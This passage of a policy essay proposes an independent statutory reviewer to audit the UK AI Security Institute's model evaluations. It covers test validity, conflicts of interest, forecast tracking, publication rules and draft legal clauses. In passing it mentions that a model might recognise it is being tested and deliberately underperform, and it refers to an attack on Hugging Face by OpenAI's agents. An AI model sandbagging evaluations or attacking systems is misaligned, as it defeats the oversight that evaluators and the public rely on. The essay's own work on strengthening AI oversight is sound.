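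Such mistakes are a real risk. Narayan has acknowledged that testers set impossible tasks in some of the summer's incidents. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend as "notoriously difficult" to construct. A company's limits on access can also spoil a test, and a model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly.

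Repeating a faulty test will not reveal the fault. A better check is to ask a skilled person, or a model with known abilities, to complete the task under the same conditions. If they cannot do it either, the task may be impossible. The reviewer's staff should also read some of the failed attempts in full to distinguish models that nearly succeeded from those that misunderstood the instructions. For the few results that matter most, someone outside AISI should design a new test of the same ability without seeing the old one. If the two tests produce different results, the reviewer may not be able to tell which is right, but ministers should know that the result depends on the test used.

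The number of attempts can also mislead. The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, but 300 attempts at one puzzle provide little evidence about other puzzles of the same kind. Ten attempts at each of 30 puzzles would usually be more informative, though the reviewer could not apply the rule to them as 300 independent attempts.

### Conflicts of interest and failed forecasts

A check for conflicts of interest should begin with the people who worked on the sampled reports. The reviewer can compare their shareholdings, former employers and job applications with the companies whose models they tested. The reviewer could also ask about AISI two questions from the House of Commons letter about ARIA's chair: what assessment did the government make before it allowed someone to hold two jobs at once, and what stops commercially valuable information from passing between them?

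Some conflicts of interest involve two government jobs, such as Jade Leung's roles at AISI and the AI Taskforce. Nothing suggests that this conflict has affected a report, but the reviewer could check whether anyone who advises ministers on AI also commented on AISI's drafts.

The institute as a whole can also have a conflict of interest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. The article accepts that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but argues that they are not independent of industry influence. A reviewer could look for evidence of that influence by comparing how CAISI handled complaints from American companies with how it treated Chinese models, whose developers had no agreement with it.

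The reviewer should then compare AISI's expectations with later events. When AISI finishes a test, it should record what it expects to go wrong within a year and how likely it thinks each is. If its judgement is good, about a fifth of the events it rates at 20% should happen. After an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the reviewer would ask whether AISI had tested the model, what it had predicted and whether anyone had listened.

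Checking AISI's forecasts against later incidents will take years to produce clear results, because serious incidents are still fairly rare and AISI may not have tested the models involved. A forecast can also look wrong because its warning worked. If AISI predicts that a model will leak dangerous information and the company fixes the fault, the leak will not happen. The record of forecasts therefore needs to include what companies did in response.

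### Publishing the findings

The public report should contain every conclusion, the size of the sample, the number of altered reports and the number of reruns that produced a different result. A closed annex can hold evidence that might help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets. In Britain, the annex could go to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and stay on file for the next reviewer.

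The FRONTIER Act has useful rules on this for private auditors. Their reports would have to describe any important limits on what they could see. The public version could omit material only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets and national security, and would have to describe and justify any omission. An official could privately read the full report to settle a dispute about an omission. For an audit of AISI, someone outside the Cabinet Office should have this role, perhaps one of IPCO's judges.

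### Draft legal powers

An office like this needs a statute. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, was created under an executive order, and the Trump administration disbanded it in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation. A British Act could include the following clauses, which other countries could adopt with small changes.

1. The reviewer may examine any work of the institute, and any use that ministers or public authorities make of its results.
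2. Despite any other law or agreement, the institute must give the reviewer prompt access to all the information it holds, including anything a company supplied in confidence. The reviewer decides what is relevant.
3. The reviewer may search the institute's systems, interview its staff in private and repeat its tests.
4. The institute must keep raw results, drafts and comments on drafts for at least five years. Its agreements with companies must allow the reviewer to retest a model for at least one year.
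5. Anyone who knowingly withholds, destroys or falsifies information that the reviewer has requested commits an offence. So does any member of the reviewer's staff who discloses a company's secrets without authority.
6. The government must publish each report within 30 days. It may remove material only to protect national security, public safety or trade secrets, and must announce and explain every cut.
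7. The government must answer every recommendation within 60 days of publication. It must either accept the recommendation and give a date for carrying it out, or refuse it and give reasons.
8. If the government misses a deadline, the responsible minister must explain the delay to a parliamentary committee within two weeks.
9. The reviewer serves a single fixed term, and the government may end it early only for proven misconduct and with Parliament's consent.

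The second clause matters most because much of what the reviewer needs will have come from companies under confidentiality agreements, and AISI's lawyers could otherwise argue that the institute must not share it. The clause follows Canada's rule for NSIRA and covers only material the institute already holds, not a company's internal files. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting private auditors demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems directly from the largest developers.

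The five-year rule in the fourth clause also comes from that bill. Keeping old models available for a year would be harder to arrange, because access is voluntary in Britain and companies could refuse to sign. Ministers might have to accept a shorter period until Parliament gives AISI a legal right to test models.

A 60-day deadline for replies would be a large improvement on Australia, where the response on police hacking took about seven months. It would still be much longer than the 14 days the FRONTIER Act would give a company to say how it was correcting the faults its auditor had found. The requirement to accept or refuse a recommendation is meant to stop a government from merely "noting" it.

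### Objections to an AI reviewer

Companies may stop sharing their models if another office can read the test results. This objection is serious because AISI cannot force them to cooperate, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Recent statements by the companies are mildly reassuring. An OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory outside reviews in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". But a company may support a law that binds all its competitors and still object to a British official rereading its confidential test results.

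A better reason to expect cooperation is that companies that walk away lose the state institutes' help. CEPA points out that these institutes know things about national security that the companies do not. The reviewer could begin with downloadable models and completed tests, and spend a year or two showing that the office can keep secrets. If a company withdrew anyway, the reviewer should be free to name it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has noted that even now, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release. If keeping the companies' goodwill means nobody may ever check AISI's work, Parliament should make access compulsory.

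A lawyer working alone could not judge tests of AI models, so a reviewer modelled too closely on Britain's terrorism reviewer would fail. But barristers are good at much of the audit, such as finding a missing test, asking who deleted a paragraph or noticing that "failed 60 times" has become "cannot". Rerunning tests requires engineers, so the reviewer should either be one or have a technical deputy with the right to publish a dissent. Pay will be a difficulty because the office would compete for staff with AI companies and AISI. It could offer short secondments to university researchers, who may be easier to attract for a year than for a career.

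The speed of AI development is a stronger argument against annual reports than against having a reviewer. Anderson thought the old yearly schedule for reviewing British terrorism laws was left over from the annual votes to renew them. An AI reviewer could publish the sample audit annually and issue short notes on urgent problems as they arose. The FRONTIER Act would require private auditors to report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer held. The seven-day deadline would also suit a reviewer who discovered that ministers were relying on a faulty test.

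Some of the audit's findings would also remain useful after the models are no longer in use, such as a finding that AISI softened its reports on two models last year because their developers complained. A quarterly random sample would be less useful, because AISI may not complete 22 evaluations in three months.

The hardest objection to answer is that the reviewer's approval could hide problems, as Lord Carlile's did with port powers. Anderson thought that when a law works well, "it is right (and may be reassuring) to say so". Reassurance is riskier here because a minister could tell Parliament that the independent reviewer had found no fault with AISI, and many listeners would take that to mean the models were safe. A company might make the same claim in its advertising.

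The reviewer can make this harder by never approving a model and by starting each report with what the audit did not cover: tests that nobody could repeat, companies that refused access, and dangers AISI had no test for. The office should also correct ministers in public, within days, when they claim too much. That may damage relations with the department that pays for it, which is another reason for Parliament to set its budget.
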